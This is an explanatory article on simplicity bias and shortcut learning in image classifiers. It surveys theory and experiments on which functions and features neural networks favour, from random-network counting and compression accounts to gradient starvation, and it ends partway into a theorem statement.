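# Simplicity bias in deep vision networks and its failure modes

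## What simplicity bias and shortcut learning mean

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a trained neural network to adopt a simple rule when more complex rules fit the training data as well or better. An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a category such as "cow" or "bus", using a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers study simplicity bias in image classifiers partly because it may explain why they work on pictures outside their training set. It may also explain why some classifiers score very well in the laboratory by using the grass in a picture, or a mark in one corner, and then fail when the grass or the mark is gone. This failure is called shortcut learning. A network can show either simplicity bias or shortcut learning without the other, though many papers treat them as the same thing.

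### How a classifier arrives at a rule

Training starts with a collection of images, each labelled with the right answer. The network's parameters are random at first, so its first answers are guesses. A loss function calculates a number for how wrong each answer is. An optimiser, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on a handful of images, and makes that change. After many repetitions, the network labels most of the training images correctly. Developers then try it on a test set of images they held back. They usually split one collection at random, so the test images are new to the network but otherwise resemble the training images.

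Most networks in this literature are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it detects the same local patterns at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the image. A vision-language model learns from images together with text. The best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, scores how well an image matches a written description and comes in convolutional and transformer versions.

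The training procedure doesn't specify which rule a network should learn when several fit the data. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* illustrates the general problem with curves. An unlimited number of them pass through any finite set of points, so a straight line and a wild curve can both fit the observations perfectly, and the observations give no reason to favour either. The same holds for images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have worked: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to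 chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category, so it had learned position. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version by three of the same authors in The Gradient, points out that shape and position were both valid solutions, so there were no grounds to expect the network to favour either, although people expect it to use shape.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one rule over another that fits the same data. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. Their toy problem illustrates the role of architecture. A convolutional network would have had trouble with the position rule because it applies the same filters everywhere, so a different design could have produced a different rule from the same pictures. Simplicity bias is one inductive bias among several, and *A Modern Look at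 Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) describes it as present to some degree even before training starts.

### Features, predictivity and availability

A feature is any property of an image that a classifier can use to predict the label, such as a colour, an outline or a type of background. When conditions differ from those in the training data, a core feature still predicts the label because it defines the class, while a shortcut fails. Many papers use the term "spurious feature" for much the same thing as a shortcut.

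Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 of the camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 photographs right, or 95%, and will score about 95% on a test set from the same source. If the proportions are reversed, so that 475 of the cows stand on sand and 475 of the camels on grass, the same rule gets only 50 right, or 5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A rule based on the animal's shape would score about the same on both sets. The developer could also find evidence of the problem in the ordinary test set by scoring each combination of animal and background separately, since the background rule gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong.

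*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that make a network likely to use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. The background in the example has a predictivity of 95%. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the image. The background is probably more available than the cow's outline, because grass fills much of the frame with one colour, while the outline changes with every pose. In the paper's experiments, networks sometimes relied on a more available feature even though a less available one predicted the labels better.

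Reliance on a shortcut is not enough to demonstrate simplicity bias, because the shortcut may be the best single predictor available. If shape identifies the animal in 99% of the photographs, a network that relies on the background is using a worse predictor, and that needs explaining. But if many of the animals are tiny or half hidden, so that shape identifies only 90% of them, the background becomes the better predictor, and even a learner with no simplicity bias would rely on it. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far their networks departed from a statistically optimal classifier, rather than only recording that the networks used the shortcut.

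These definitions are not settled. In their experiments, Hermann and colleagues define a shortcut as less predictive than the core feature, but Geirhos and colleagues do not require this. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) raise a similar problem with the term "feature" in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, and say this is why earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images, in which features are easier to define.

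### A general account of shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network might learn according to which tests the rules pass. Most conceivable rules fail on the training images. Overfitted rules work on the training images but fail on the held-out test set. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail on out-of-distribution data, meaning images from conditions that differ from those of training. The intended rule passes all three tests. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule by a high score on an ordinary test set, however large the set is.

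They trace shortcuts to two conditions. First, the training data must contain features that correlate with the label but don't define it. Ordinary photographs contain many, such as the grass that cows usually stand on, and adding more photographs of the same world will not remove the correlation. Second, the classifier must combine features in a way that relies on these correlations. This can happen because a classifier only has to separate the labels in its training set, which it can do without a full account of what makes something a cow. They add that the standard loss function makes the problem worse, because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

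A network that relies on a shortcut can therefore still generalise. If it has learned to recognise sheep by the grass behind them, it will apply that rule to new fields of grass. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They also give an example from animals, in which laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of maze walls were actually smelling the paint.

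The paper's conclusion that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution" cannot be tested if the only evidence that a solution is easy is that a network learned it. The paper acknowledges that what makes a solution easy is an open question. The claim becomes testable only when someone measures ease, or simplicity, before training and independently of the outcome. The paper also recommends out-of-distribution tests on which most current models struggle. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a collection of them will overstate how often classifiers fail in general.

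### Simple rules can be right, and shortcuts can be complex

Papers on vision often treat shortcuts as the direct product of simplicity bias. *What do neural networks learn in image classification* (2023) nearly equates the simple patterns that networks learn with shortcuts. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the bias leads to shortcut learning when the data contain spurious correlations. That condition matters because a simple rule does harm only if it is unreliable. A classifier that tells red traffic lights from green ones by colour uses a very simple rule, and the rule is correct. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give an intermediate case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Colour separates white swans from bears in most pictures but fails on polar bears, while a more complex rule about shape would be almost perfect.

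Shortcuts can also be complex. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a network had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The core feature was the digit's shape. Its colour was a simple shortcut, while a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels was a complex one, because the network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use it. When the shortcut was colour, networks relied on it with little training data and switched to shape as the data grew. When the shortcut was the watermark, networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark only when they had more. Simplicity bias therefore led networks to use the colour shortcut but delayed their use of the watermark. Because the experiment used artificial images with features that the researchers could control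 separately, it shows that simplicity bias can protect against a shortcut, but not how often it does so with photographs.

Researchers first used simplicity bias to explain why networks generalise well, and later to explain why they fail. Neural networks are large enough to memorise randomly assigned labels, yet when trained on real labels they usually do well on new examples. Several groups proposed that this is because training tends to find simple functions rather than complicated ones that also fit the data. But the same networks also made errors after tiny changes to an image or a modest change of setting. Shah and colleagues argued that one bias could account for both the good generalisation and these errors. On datasets they designed, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature and ignored complex ones, even when the complex ones predicted the label better. They conjectured that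 this extends to real data.

Simplicity bias is not to blame for every failure. When Chang and colleagues adjusted its strength in CLIP models, a stronger bias was associated with better accuracy on out-of-distribution images but less resistance to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

### Two meanings of "the simplest interpretation"

The phrase "the simplest interpretation consistent with the data" means different things in machine learning and the psychology of perception. In machine learning, the data are usually a whole training set, and the interpretation is a rule that connects images to labels. Perceptual psychologists use the phrase for a single image and a description of the scene that produced it. For example, when a drawing shows a square overlapping a disc, people normally report a complete disc behind the square. They rarely report a disc with a notch that happens to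 fit the square exactly, although that matches the drawing just as well.

The psychological idea goes back to the Gestalt school of the early twentieth century and its law of *Prägnanz*, which holds that perception organises its input as well as conditions allow. Van Geert and Wagemans (2023), in *Prägnanz in visual perception*, warn against reducing this to "few elements". Prägnanz depends on how simple the whole is as the observer experiences it, and a good organisation can also be rich or meaningful. Psychologists also disagree about whether simplicity is the right notion. *The Limiting Case of Amodal Completion* holds that the simplest description of a scene is also the most likely one. A published reply, *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood*, disputes how that paper handles simplicity and likelihood, and treats simplicity as one force in perception that interacts with others.

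A network could easily prefer simple rules without preferring simple descriptions of scenes. In Marty and colleagues' formulation, this is because simplicity is measured by the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to record the labels the rule leaves undetermined. The image is taken as given, so a better description of it saves no bits. "Mostly green means cow" is a short rule whether the picture holds one cow, three cows or half a cow behind a fence, and a network that follows it need not represent the hidden half. Some networks may still come to organise scenes roughly as people do, if that helps with the labels, but only tests on single images can show whether they have.

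### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can prove mathematically that a given kind of network favours simple functions under stated assumptions. The networks in these proofs are usually small or idealised, so researchers have to test whether the result also holds for a large classifier. Experiments with planted cues give more direct evidence. The researcher sets how predictive and how available each cue is, then changes one of these properties. If the network's reliance on the cues changes too, that is good evidence of cause. These experiments don't show how often natural photographs present the same choice between cues.

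Case studies of classifiers trained on real images reveal shortcuts that nobody deliberately put in the data. But researchers seldom know how well every feature in such data predicts the label, so they cannot easily tell whether the learner or the dataset is biased. Giving people and machines the same perceptual tests can show whether they respond to the same properties of an image and make errors on the same pictures. These tests alone cannot show whether a difference between people and machines comes from the architecture, the training data or the task.

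The most direct evidence would come from changing the bias and measuring how the errors change. Researchers would also have to confirm that the bias is what they changed, which is hard. When Chang and colleagues applied two methods meant to alter simplicity bias in CLIP models, a measure adapted from earlier work showed no consistent trend, so they had to devise a new one.

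## Theory of which functions networks favour

According to one line of theory, a network has a simplicity bias before it has seen any training images. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce exactly the same behaviour. If far more settings produce simple behaviour than complex behaviour, a search through the settings will probably end at something simple, even if the search procedure does not favour simplicity. To test this, researchers need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what networks learn.

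### Measuring the complexity of a function

The theory usually starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce them.

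To apply this to a classifier, researchers list its answer to every possible input in a fixed order and treat the list as the object. Suppose a classifier takes seven bits, each 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. Such a classifier is a Boolean function. It has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely. If the inputs are in counting order, the rule "answer 1 when the first bit is 1" produces 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is easy to describe. Most other strings have no pattern.

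No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so researchers use substitutes. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on a file-compression method that builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so its complexity is low. This measure can miss regularities. For example, it assigns high complexity to the binary digits of pi, although a short program generates them.

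Description length is a broader term. It means the number of bits needed to state a rule in a particular code, which need not be the shortest code possible. Some researchers also count the bits needed to record the labels the rule fails to predict.

### Counting the functions that random networks produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the counting argument directly. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with them. They built a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. They set its parameters at random, recorded its output for each of the 128 possible inputs, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates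 P(f), the probability that random parameters produce f.

There are 2^128 possible functions of this kind, or about 3 × 10^38, and the researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them. Some functions appeared repeatedly in ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not happen if all were equally likely. All of the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The result hardly changed when the researchers drew the parameters from a different distribution. It was not specific to Lempel-Ziv complexity either, since frequent functions also tended to have short Boolean expressions. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although this comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the functions in the sample.

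They compared these frequencies with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function, while a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on the function. If a = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, and twenty more bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

The bound sets only a maximum probability. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits can have a probability of at most about one in a million, but its actual probability could be one in a trillion. So although any likely function must be simple, some simple functions may be unlikely, perhaps because the network's design makes them hard to express. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a result that a randomly drawn function will usually have a probability close to the bound, but this does not guarantee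 that a particular simple function will.

The mathematics applies to maps that are simple to describe and that send many inputs to the same output. It implies that any strong bias in such a map will favour simple outputs, but it doesn't prove that networks have a simplicity bias. The evidence for that bias comes from the sampling.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that when the function to be learned is simple, the parameter settings that fit the training data can occupy a substantial share of the parameter space. Drawing parameters at random until they fit the data perfectly would then take few attempts.

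### Weakening the bias

Sampling random networks can show that the bias exists, but not that it explains why trained networks do well on new examples. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) identify this as the weakness of the 2018 work, which two of them co-wrote. The earlier experiments could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have produced the good results.

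The researchers varied the strength of the simplicity bias through the activation function, the non-linear operation that each unit applies to its combined inputs. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In a ReLU network, the simplicity bias hardly depends on how widely the random starting weights vary. But in a network with tanh units, which use an S-shaped curve, a wider spread of weights weakens the bias. The researchers therefore compared two ten-layer tanh networks that differed only in this spread, which was 1 in the strongly biased network and 8 in the weakly biased one.

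Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors, and was then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs, because fitting the training inputs does not constrain the function's values on the rest. On simple target functions, the strongly biased network did much better than chance and significantly better than the weakly biased one. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex ones.

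The researchers estimate that even the weakly biased network made its simplest functions about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. That wasn't enough to make a random draw likely to be simple, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. The strongly biased network came close to this balance. If each extra bit instead divides a function's probability by 2^0.8, then over 100 bits the number of functions grows by a factor of 2^100 while the probability of each falls by a factor of only 2^80. The complex functions are then about a million times more likely as a group, although each one is far less likely than a simple one.

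Widely spread weights may also make a network harder to train well. To separate this effect from that of bias, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcomes of training without using the training algorithm. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random parameters produce a function of that complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training set. These predictions closely matched the functions that trained networks found, for both networks and several targets. In this small system, the difference in performance therefore probably comes from the difference in bias.

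The researchers also trained fully connected tanh networks, which lack the local filters of a convolutional network, on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs in ten classes. Errors on new images rose as the spread of the weights or the number of layers increased. When the researchers corrupted some of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had with Boolean functions. But the systems were too large to repeat the full calculation for images, so the argument that the same mechanism is at work is based on the similarity of the results.

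### Simplicity bias depends on the architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Neural Redshift* whether this bias is a property of neural networks in general. They gave networks of many designs random weights and calculated each network's output over a regular grid of inputs. With two inputs, the output can be drawn as a greyscale picture, where a simple function looks like a smooth gradient and a complex one like television static. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the function, by the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression, and found that the measures correlated closely.

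Nearly all ReLU networks with random weights computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. The number of units per layer had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, removed the influence of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention does, raised complexity. A vision transformer contains residual connections, layer normalisation and attention, so its bias depends on the balance of their effects. Teney and colleagues found that untrained copies of GPT-2, a language transformer, produced relatively compressible text, but this result may not hold for transformers that process images.

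They also built a network with no preference for any frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. It could be trained like any other network, but they found it practically useless because it had no bias.

Two further experiments linked the bias of untrained networks to what networks learn. In one, a network had to add several whole numbers, divide the total by 10, 7 or 4, and report whether the remainder fell in the lower part of its range. The smaller the divisor, the faster the right answer alternates as the total grows. ReLU networks fitted the training data in every version but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a factor that scaled each unit's input. The rule has low Kolmogorov complexity because it takes one line of code, but its output changes rapidly as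 the inputs change. On this task, at least, the bias of ReLU networks is better described as a preference for slowly varying functions than for short programs.

In the other experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predicted a numerical label. Networks that had a low-complexity bias before training relied on the colour as a shortcut. Raising the scaling factor weakened this bias and improved networks' accuracy on the digit up to a point, after which accuracy fell again. The researchers had made the relationship between colour and label linear, which made the difference between the cues unusually clear.

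These findings limit the counting argument to particular designs, including the ReLU networks that dominated computer vision for years. They also explain why Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias in tanh networks but not in ReLU ones.

### From Boolean functions to photographs

Researchers can list every output of a Boolean function of seven inputs, but they can't do this for a classifier of photographs. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^3,072 possible images. Researchers therefore have to describe a classifier by its outputs on a sample of images.

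Valle Pérez and colleagues gave a four-layer convolutional network random parameters, recorded how it labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and estimated the probability of each set of labels. They compared these probabilities with the critical sample ratio, which measures how many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The more probable labellings had fewer images near a boundary. This is good evidence that random convolutional networks tend to give the same answer to similar images.

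This result does not show that networks favour backgrounds over animals, because the method treats two rules as the same function if they give the same labels to the sample. The rules "grass means cow" and "cow-shaped means cow" agree on 95% of the photographs in the earlier example of cows and camels, so their complexities on that sample would differ little, if at all. To find out which rule takes up more of the parameter space, researchers need images on which the rules disagree. Such images are rare in ordinary collections, but experiments with planted cues supply them.

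Analyses of networks with random weights also leave out the effects of training. Gradient descent is a separate source of bias, and Teney and colleagues accept that it can reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find. Many classifiers in use also start from pretrained weights, and the distribution of functions around that starting point could be quite different.

### Learning as compression

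The results on random networks explain why simple functions have an advantage, but not how much evidence it takes to overcome it. Marty and colleagues offer a theory of this in which a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. To transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, the sender can first send a rule that predicts them. The more accurate the rule, the fewer bits the sender must add to correct its predictions.

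If a rule gives the correct label a probability q, an efficient code needs −log2(q) bits to transmit that label. That is 1 bit when q is 50%, 0.074 bits when it is 95% and 4.32 bits when it is 5%. The background rule for cows and camels is right for 95% of the photographs. If it gives 95% probability to the animal that the background suggests, the code needs an average of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits per label.

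The total for N labels is the cost of the rule plus N times the average label cost. If the labels contain random errors, every rule has to pay for those errors, so this part of the cost can't affect the choice. Subtracting it leaves the excess label cost, which measures how far the rule's probabilities depart from the true ones. The ideal learner therefore chooses the rule that minimises

rule cost + N × excess label cost.

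The two terms correspond roughly to the availability and predictivity that Hermann and colleagues separated. The term for the rule is fixed, while the other grows with every image. As the number of images increases, the favoured rule therefore shifts from the simpler one to the more accurate one.

In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to state plus 0.30 bits per label, and a robust rule takes 1,000 bits to state plus 0.05 bits per label. The robust rule needs 900 more bits to state but saves 0.25 bits on each label, so it uses fewer bits in total after 900 ÷ 0.25 = 3,600 labels. If the shortcut were less predictive and needed 0.50 bits per label, the break-even point would fall to 2,000 labels.

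A complex cue, such as a collection of marks left by particular cameras, may predict the training labels even better than the robust rule but be unreliable elsewhere. If the cue takes 5,000 bits plus 0.01 bits per label, it needs 4,000 more bits than the robust rule initially but 0.04 fewer for each label. Its total is therefore smaller once there are more than 4,000 ÷ 0.04 = 100,000 labels.

| Number of labels | Shortcut (bits) | Robust rule (bits) | Complex cue (bits) | Cheapest |
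|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 5,010 | Shortcut |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 5,036 | Shortcut and robust rule tie |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 5,100 | Robust rule |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Robust rule and complex cue tie |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 11,000 | 7,000 | Complex cue |

In this case the learner uses the robust rule only between 3,600 and 100,000 labels. More data makes the classifier more reliable under new conditions below that range but less reliable above it, where its score on an ordinary test set still continues to improve. The range exists only if some unreliable cue predicts the training labels better than the robust rule does; otherwise, more data of the same kind does no harm.

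### Testing the compression account

Using coloured, watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues observed both the switch from colour to shape and the switch from shape to the watermark. To test the switch away from a simple shortcut, they removed the watermark and made colour agree with the label 75% of the time, while shape always predicted it.

To test whether networks would move towards a complex cue, the researchers reversed 15% of the labels, so that shape could predict the label at most 85% of the time. They also used two colour codes equally often. In one, green meant a small digit and red a large one, and the other swapped these meanings, so colour alone did not help predict the label. A watermark identified which code applied to each image, but to use it a network had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 for each code. Networks that switched to the watermark lost accuracy on images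 where only shape predicted the label.

The researchers then varied how predictive the cues were and how many watermarks there were. The number of images at which they predicted each switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the number at which trained networks switched. The switch to shape came earlier when the colour cue was noisier, and the switch away from shape came later when there were more watermarks. Networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches features at a single point. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network can partly use both features near the switch.

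How much the correlation explains depends on how the rule cost was measured. New networks were trained on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the label, and the rule cost was the total extra label cost they incurred before their performance levelled off. A rule therefore counts as simple if this type of network can learn it from few examples. The predictions could have failed, because the measurements came from separate datasets in which the cues did not compete. But this way of measuring cost makes it less surprising that networks adopt a high-cost rule only when they have many examples. The theory can predict which cue a network will use from measurements of how quickly the network learns each cue, but it doesn't explain why the network learns colour faster than shape.

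The experiment also used small, fully connected networks, because the method requires training from scratch many times. Photographs usually contain many overlapping, partly predictive features, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a network might blend several of these rather than switch between them. They suggest that earlier training on varied images would make a robust rule simpler for a network, which would then adopt it sooner.

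### Whether simple rules are more likely to be true

Many of these papers invoke Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence. If simple rules are more likely to be true, simplicity bias would explain why networks succeed on new images. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that this step has not been justified. "Benign interpolation" is their term for a network fitting its training data perfectly and still doing well on new data.

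Classical learning theory proves a link between simplicity and success on new data, but the simplicity is a property of the whole set of rules a learner can choose from. Suppose a learner has ten rules and 10,000 training photographs. Any one rule is unlikely to score much better on those photographs than on others from the same source, and with only ten rules, probably none will. The chosen rule's training score is then a good guide to its future score, even if all ten rules are extremely complicated. The argument fails when the set is so rich that it contains a rule to fit any possible labelling of the photographs, as is the case for large networks.

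The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the individual rule the network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data in the same way. Some recent mathematical guarantees come close, but they are informative only when the rules that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data.

The simplicity of an individual rule also depends on the language used to describe it. The rule "answer 1 when the first input is 1" produces a tidy string when the 128 inputs are in counting order, but a random-looking one when they are shuffled. Changing the programming language alters an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but for a string of 128 bits that amount can be larger than the differences in complexity that matter. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg makes a related criticism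 of the Boolean experiments by Mingard and colleagues. Every method of prediction corresponds to some measure of description length, so every method has some simplicity bias. He sees little use in treating the bias of one type of network as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

Other researchers are trying to connect the different measures of simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small amounts to strongly preferring functions that short programs can compute. This would make the definition of "simple" less arbitrary, but there would still be no proof that such functions are more likely to be right.

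The criticism applies less to the experiments than to the use of Occam's razor to interpret them. Mingard and colleagues attribute success to the combination of a bias and structured data, and their own networks failed on complex targets. This supports the claim that the bias helps when the target is simple in the sense that the network favours. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the labels of photographs meet that condition.

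Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to do so. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to accept as a general claim. Another is to assume that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third is to study one domain at a time. For example, they cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that photographs share a particular statistical structure, including correlations among several pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to it. They also cite later work in which Teney and others found ReLU networks close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. The domain-by-domain approach looks the most promising for image classifiers, because its claims are specific enough to check.

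But even a complete explanation of this kind would not show that networks learn core features, because shortcuts also work on new images from the same source as the training images. The classical theory and the puzzle of benign interpolation both concern only such images.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for nearly the opposite of Occam's razor. Object recognition took millions of years to evolve and engineers failed at it for decades, so a very simple solution probably relies on superficial features of the training data. The paper's historical example is the perceptron, a one-layer network that people once hoped would master vision. The paper recommends using a low-capacity network to look for shortcuts, because if such a network does well on a hard problem, the dataset probably contains one. This is a sensible warning sign for cues such as colour, though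 it would probably miss a cue like the watermark, which is unreliable but hard to learn.

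## Theory of which features training learns first

The bias that gradient descent adds comes from the order in which a network learns features. Early in training, the network learns whatever feature lowers the loss quickly. Once it can use that feature to label the training images correctly, the remaining loss may be too small for it to learn much about the others.

Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that their networks first learned what was essentially a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights, and then learned more complex functions as training went on. They could not explain why the linear stage came first or say which measure of complexity was right. Refinetti and colleagues (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjectured that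 a classifier first uses the lower-order statistics of its inputs, such as averages, and only later those that involve several pixels at once.

### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of a network to fit the slowly varying, low-frequency waves that make up a function before the rapidly varying, high-frequency ones.

Frequency in this sense describes the classifier's function. It differs from the spatial frequency of an image, which is how quickly brightness changes across the picture. Suppose a classifier's score for "zebra" rises steadily with the contrast of fine stripes. The stripes have a high spatial frequency, but the function varies slowly. A classifier that changed its answer with every 1% increase in average brightness would use the lowest spatial frequency in the picture, yet its function would vary rapidly. Spectral bias alone therefore gives no reason to expect networks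 to learn blurred outlines before textures. Tests on real images are needed to find out which spatial frequencies serve as shortcuts.

The theory is clearest for very wide networks in the lazy regime, where each parameter barely moves during training. If such a network trains on squared error, its error splits into independent parts, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate. Suppose the slowly varying part of a function has a rate of 1 and the rapidly varying part a rate of 0.01. After 5 units of training time, the error in the slowly varying part has fallen to e^(−5), or 0.7% of its initial size, while the error in the rapidly varying part is still at e^(−0.05), or 95%. After 500 units, the error in the rapidly varying part has also fallen to 0.7%. The network therefore learns the rapidly varying part much later, and fails to learn it only if training stops early.

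Frequency is only one way to define simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists it among several definitions in the literature that are not equivalent, so a result about frequency may not hold for another measure, such as the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary.

### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is also called logistic loss. Under this loss the features no longer progress independently. Let m be an example's margin, the network's score in favour of the correct class, which is negative if the network is wrong. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the weight of that example in the gradient is

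1 / (1 + e^m).

The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, when the network is undecided, and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. If a network learns one feature early and uses it to bring every example to a margin of 5, the signal left for learning any other feature is roughly 1/75 of what it was at the start.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its simplified setting, one feature occurred in every example of a class and another in only some of them, and the common feature slowed the learning of the rarer one.

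Exceptions to the feature learned first preserve some of the signal for learning other features. In the earlier example, the background identifies the animal in 950 of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. A classifier that uses only the background minimises its loss by giving the likelier animal a probability of 95%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94 on the 950 photographs and −2.94 on the other 50. Each of the 950 then has a weight of 0.05, and each of the 50 has a weight of 0.95. If shape identifies every animal, the total signal for learning shape is 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, about a fifth of the 500 at the start, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions. Starvation should therefore be worst when a shortcut has no exceptions, or when the network is large enough to memorise them.

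Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a theorem. They define a feature as a direction in the space of the network's gradients, which need not match anything a person would call a visual feature. Each feature has a strength s, and the trained network has a response z* to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2:

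dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0.

The theorem establishes this inequality for a network in the lazy regime, trained on two classes with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large parameters. It assumes two slightly coupled features, with feature 1 the stronger. The response to feature 2 falls, but the theorem does not imply that it reaches zero. Hermann and colleagues point out that this notion of strength combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem cannot show which one causes the starvation.

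Pezeshki and colleagues showed a more complete version of the effect in a small experiment. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clouds of points. When the clouds interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the clouds were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

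Starvation may help when the dominant feature also works on new images, because it can keep the network from learning weaker features that would lead to overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict the moves in the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They are less concerned that the network learns to follow the arrows than that, once it does, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

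### A theorem about one linear and one slab feature

Shah and colleagues proved a stronger result for an artificial dataset with d coordinates and a label of −1 or 1. The first coordinate is linear, with a value of −1 for one class and 1 for the other, so a single threshold separates them. The second is a "three-slab" coordinate, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so separating them takes two thresholds, one on each side of 0. Both coordinates predict the label perfectly, and the remaining d − 2 contain random noise. They measure simplicity by the number of linear pieces a boundary needs, a measure fixed before training, and by this measure the first coordinate is simpler.

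The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units:

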